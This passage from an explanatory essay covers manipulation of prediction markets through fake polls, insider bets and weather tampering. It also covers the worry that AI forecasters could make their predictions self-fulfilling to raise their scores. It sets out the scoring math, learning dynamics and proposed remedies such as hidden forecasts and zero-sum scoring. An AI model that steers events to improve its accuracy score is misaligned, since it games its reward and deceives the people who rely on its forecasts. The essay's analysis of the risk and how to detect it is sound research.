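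Harry Enten, a journalist at FiveThirtyEight, traced the poll to a chat room for PredictIt users, where someone claimed to have founded Delphi Analytica and boasted about the publicity. A trader who bet against Stabenow at 78 cents and sold when her price was lowest would have made 15 cents per contract. But PredictIt limited each trader to $850 in any one contract at the time, so a single account could have made only about $580 before fees. Michael McDonald, a political scientist who had followed the chat room, thought the main aim was to fool the press and that money came second, and the small potential profit supports his view. A spokesman for Delphi Analytica denied that it had tried to move the market.

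The poll may have affected the race as well as the price. Kid Rock shared it and soon afterwards said he would take a "hard look" at running, though he never ran. If the poll's invented numbers encouraged him, they worked like the honest forecasts that change voters' behaviour.

Besides Delphi Analytica, an outfit called CSP Polling claimed to have surveyed several other races in 2017, and it kept releasing polls after FiveThirtyEight had identified it as fake. According to a legal paper that Sempere quotes, such polls can still influence traders because prices move so fast that anyone who stops to check a poll may miss the chance to profit from it. Acting on an unverified poll can therefore be reasonable.

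### Trading on secret information

Hours before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet more than $30,000 that he would lose power. DL News put the account's total payout at over $436,000, implying an average price of about 7 cents per contract. US authorities later arrested a soldier over the bets, and Polymarket said it was increasing its monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026).

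The soldier allegedly helped plan and carry out the raid, so in one sense he caused the event, but nothing suggests that the raid took place because of the bet. He allegedly traded on what he knew, and his purchases would have moved the price towards the truth, which is what a prediction market is supposed to reward. The trades would have harmed the people who sold to him and could have endangered the other soldiers, since an enemy watching the price could have noticed that something was about to happen.

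Betting on secret information can also lead to interference. An official who has bet on the date of a military operation has a reason to oppose delaying it, and others would struggle to tell whether that advice was honest.

### When informed traders can correct a price

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation can make prices more accurate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and somebody pushes its price up to 85 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell and expect to gain 15 cents per contract, so the manipulator is in effect paying better-informed people to trade. Dai and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view. Hanson and Ryan Oprea showed in a theoretical model that a manipulator can improve accuracy. In laboratory markets, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that the effects of documented attempts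 to manipulate real markets soon faded.

This is a good defence against misleading traders. The Stabenow contract recovered about half its loss on the same day, though one partial recovery is limited evidence. The argument works much less well when somebody changes the event or its measurement. In Paris, the traders who knew most about the weather had the best reason to believe that 18°C would remain the day's high, and those who bet on it, unaware of the tampering, lost their money. In the Bitcoin study's model, where traders can move the price themselves, ordinary buyers of the contract also lose money, and manipulation makes the price of Bitcoin less informative.

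Redesigning the contract is more useful in these cases, as Polymarket's change to an average price showed. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the Paris bets were placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. In April 2026, US regulators approved options that pay a fixed sum if the Nasdaq-100 share index meets a stated condition. These options have stronger protection than the original Bitcoin contract. They have weekly or longer terms and settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction, which combines orders from many participants.

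Averages and auctions cannot prevent manipulation of a bet on how many times one politician will tweet. The platform can instead keep the stakes so small that threatening someone isn't worthwhile, or refuse to list the contract.

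## Systems that make the world easier to predict, and the worry about AI predictors

Several of Sempere's cases involve markets that reward surprises, but only one, the spread of permanent surnames, involves pressure to make the world more predictable. His readers suggested a few more.

### Surnames, company filings and easy questions

Permanent surnames helped states identify, tax and count people, and local populations often resisted them, according to Sempere's source, a history by James Scott, John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from an official catalogue. Sempere treats this as a prediction problem, in which the authorities wanted to know how much they could tax or conscript and pushed people to adopt unambiguous names.

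Prediction was probably a minor motive for imposing surnames. An official could forecast next year's tax revenue from earlier totals without knowing anyone's name, but states had to identify particular people to tax or conscript them. Surnames did make people easier to predict, but mostly as a side effect.

Prediction has a clearer role in company filings, which investors increasingly read with software. A study summarised by the US National Bureau of Economic Research in December 2020 found that companies expecting more machine readers make their filings easier for software to read, for example by tagging tables so that it can recognise them. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability.

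Companies also changed their wording. A dictionary published in 2011 listed words that count as negative in finance, and developers now widely use it to train software that judges a filing's tone. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on those words relative to close synonyms that appeared only in an older, general dictionary. When the share of machine downloads rose by one standard deviation, the share of listed negative words tended to fall by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand.

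The effect is small, but the comparison with synonyms is good evidence that the software caused it, since a company with better news would have used fewer negative words of both kinds. The case only partly fits what Sempere was looking for. Tagged tables make a company easier to read, but avoiding the listed words has the opposite effect, because the same bad news now gets a better score.

Sempere's superforecaster case is based on advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied these forecasters, to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help. As the commenter rightly objected, following this advice doesn't change the events. But the case does show that forecasters can raise their average on a plain accuracy score by choosing easy questions, because honest forecasters expect higher scores when one answer is nearly certain. An AI system that must answer whatever people ask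 can't choose its questions, but if people act on its answers, it could raise its average by giving answers that make the events more certain. Sempere's catalogue includes no case of a machine doing this, so the worry rests mainly on mathematics.

### What an accuracy score rewards

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, once readers have reacted to an announced probability p, the true chance of a run is

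f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Each bracket equals zero at one of the three fixed points. If q is the true chance after readers have reacted, the expected quadratic score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)². The sum of the first two terms grows as q approaches 0 or 1, so it rewards certainty in either direction. The last term penalizes the gap between p and q. The table applies this formula to the paper's function.

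| Announced chance | True chance | Reward for certainty | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Announcing that a run is certain scores best because it makes the outcome more certain than the honest 90% forecast does, and the penalty for being wrong by more than five points is tiny. The score does not reward ruin itself. If readers had reacted more strongly to reassuring forecasts than to alarming ones, the best-scoring announcement could have been one that saved the bank.

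A small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty for error. Announcing 91% instead of 90% raises the true chance to about 90.6%, which adds 0.010 to the reward for certainty and only 0.00003 to the penalty. The same thing happens at nearly every fixed point, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller. The exceptions include an outcome at exactly even odds and a forecast that has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth proper scoring rules. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, excluding forecasts that give some outcome no chance at all.

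The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose each extra point in a yes-or-no forecast moves the true chance by 0.2 points. Under the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast can then be wrong by up to 10 points. For example, if the honest forecast is 87.5%, announcing 100% makes the true chance 90% and raises the expected score from 0.78 to 0.80. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true sets of probabilities, was 0.10. The functions were all invented and linear, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real audiences would respond.

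### Whether training would produce such a system

Training may never find the forecast that would score best. In October 2019 John Maxwell argued on LessWrong that an ordinary learned predictor would not look for self-fulfilling answers by default, and he offered $100 for the first clear account of how one could go wrong. In his example, a stock analyst thinks a company's shares will stay overvalued for another month, but realises before publishing that a column saying so would make investors sell. The analyst then looks for a column that would still be true after investors had read it. A predictor that simply turns data into an answer doesn't take this extra step, and it can't use its own answer as an input because it hasn't produced the answer yet.

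Maxwell meant a system that learns from a fixed set of past situations and outcomes. Its answers cannot change those records, so training does not reward it for influencing outcomes. One commenter was thinking of a system that makes forecasts, waits for the results and then learns from them. If people act on the forecasts, they can change the results, so training could favour versions of the system whose forecasts come true because people heard them. Maxwell said this was not the design he meant and sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. The commenter thought engineers might build such a system anyway, believing they were training an ordinary predictor.

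Demski replied to Maxwell that influence could build up without any search for it. Suppose someone keeps asking the system what they will do, and often does what it predicts. The early predictions make this person's behaviour slightly more regular. The system learns the pattern, and its later predictions make the behaviour even more regular.

Another commenter gave a numerical example. When the system predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The system wrongly treats outcomes as independent of its predictions, so it learns how often each outcome occurs and predicts it that often. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. It then predicts B slightly more often, which makes B more common still, until it always predicts B. It ends up with the outcome it can predict perfectly, even though it has no model of its own influence.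 Demski cautioned that other learning methods might cycle between answers and never settle.

Maxwell is right about systems that learn only from fixed records, but not about those that learn from the results of their own published forecasts, where his critics are right. But a system can drift into self-fulfilling answers without exaggerating to raise its score. Researchers on performative prediction distinguish the two. They call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the outcome that actually followed. They call it performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better after accounting for how each forecast changes the outcome. In the bank example, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are stable, while announcing that a run is certain is optimal.

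Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to stable forecasts under suitable conditions. One is to retrain the system repeatedly on the outcomes of its latest forecasts. This removes the reward for exaggerating, but the fixed point the system reaches then depends on its first forecast. With the bank function, retraining moves a first forecast of 59% down to 10% and one of 61% up to 90%. The system would be honest in both cases, but the bank's survival would depend on a two-point difference in the first forecast.

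Something else would have to push a system towards the optimal forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes four ways this could happen:

- The model searches through possible answers and picks the one with the highest expected score, because engineers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Developers or customers keep the models with the best records, which favours influence even if no single training step does.
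- A model trained only on historical data goes into use where it knows that its answers affect events, and takes that into account.
- Developers build powerful models by some method other than the gradual adjustments they use today.

Maxwell's argument relies on training models on historical data, so the most direct challenge to it is the possibility that a model trained this way starts to use its influence later. Selection by past record needs fewer assumptions about what goes on inside the model, and makers of AI forecasters already compete on their records.

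### Proposed remedies

One approach is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer wants, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can affect outcomes. These rules reward accuracy very unevenly. Accuracy might matter vastly more when the true chance is near 67% than near 50%, so a model trained this way could be poor at forecasting close calls. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer wants.

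Armstrong and O'Rourke would instead score only the answers that nobody reads. On a small random share of questions, the system's answer stays hidden, and an automatic checker later compares it with what happened. People read the rest, but the system gets no score for those answers, so it cannot raise its score by manipulating readers.

They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was going to make 6 and the network forecast 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without its forecasts. For this company, an accurate published forecast would have been 10.5.

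Such a forecast would mislead an investor. It is more useful to a health agency deciding whether to send doctors, because the agency wants to know how many people will fall ill if nobody responds to the forecast. The design also needs questions that a machine can check and a checker that nobody can tamper with. Operators must also avoid asking a second system the same question whenever the first system's answer is hidden, because the hidden answer may then describe a world in which people have read the second system's forecast.

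Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks what would follow from each available action and then chooses one. Asking about each action separately stops the forecast from changing the outcome of a given action, but a predictor can still influence which action the decision-maker takes. In Hudson's example, taken from Othman and Sandholm, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest predictor's expected score is −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the better action, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the predictor falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested. The worse action's result is easier to predict, which raises the expected score to −0.56.

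Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action raises every score equally, so the rewards stay the same. If one predictor gives the dishonest forecast from the example and another is honest, a decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each action takes the better action. In expectation, the honest predictor then gains 0.22 and the dishonest one loses 0.22. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules such as this one can guarantee that result. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

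In Hudson's toy experiment, a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The training rewarded models for influencing the choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Hudson also tried zero-sum scoring on models that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring two different predictions from the same model against each other reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

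Real decisions are harder to divide into options. If people ask which restaurant they would enjoy without saying what they will order, the forecast can still influence the outcome, because a prediction that they will dislike the meal may lead them to order something cheap. Hudson suggests asking about options in finer and finer detail. That could work for one person's lunch, but in a bank run thousands of depositors read the forecast and each make their own decision, and nobody can list all their possible reactions in advance.

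Guaranteeing that a predictor is honest would still leave open the important choice of which honest forecast it should give. Perdomo's method learns forecasts that are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and in many cases this takes about as much data and computing power as ordinary prediction. But calibrated forecasts can still have the largest average squared error possible. The 60% bank forecast is a small example, since it is honest but leaves the outcome more uncertain than either of the other honest forecasts would.

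Perdomo sees steering events as a way to improve outcomes, since we predict disease or poverty in order to reduce them. People worried about oracles see the same steering as the danger. An accuracy score can't settle this disagreement, because a correct prediction scores the same whether the bank survives or fails.

### AI forecasters in 2026

People have more reason to act on AI forecasts than they did when Sempere wrote his post. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the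 human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute had acknowledged this and was planning to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. Metaculus reported a lead of 1.25 points for spring 2026, and Wilson (2026) reported a lead of 0.26 for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant, though professionals took the top four individual places in the summer.

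The site's seasonal Metaculus Cup shows a similar trend. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that an AI had come third in the spring contest, and judged that humans and AIs were about level after allowing for luck. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that by September an AI had won the cup for the first time.

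The contests between bots and professionals test skill when forecasts have little chance to affect events. In the spring, Metaculus kept each bot question open for only an hour and a half and hid the bots' forecasts. A hidden forecast of how many cars Tesla will deliver cannot change the number delivered. Good results in these contests are therefore no evidence of whether a system would steer events if it could.

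Metaculus did catch some bot makers raising their scores without forecasting any better. Some questions could only have whole-number answers, but the site scored them as if decimals were possible. The bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which human contestants drawing forecasts on a screen could not easily do. Metaculus converted the questions to a format that removed the advantage. As in the attack on Replication Markets, people had changed a score without affecting the outcome being predicted.

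Influence is more plausible when people read the forecasts or trade on them. One developer says his AI has already made the easy profits on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and a system that trades there affects public prices. An operator could not tell from the system's record alone whether it was changing events, because a self-fulfilling forecast looks like an accurate one. The operator could find out by withholding a random share of forecasts, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, and comparing outcomes after published and withheld forecasts. Any consistent difference would measure the forecasts' influence. To show that the system was using this influence to improve its score, the operator would also have to find that it gave different answers when it expected people to read them, and that those answers made the outcomes more certain.
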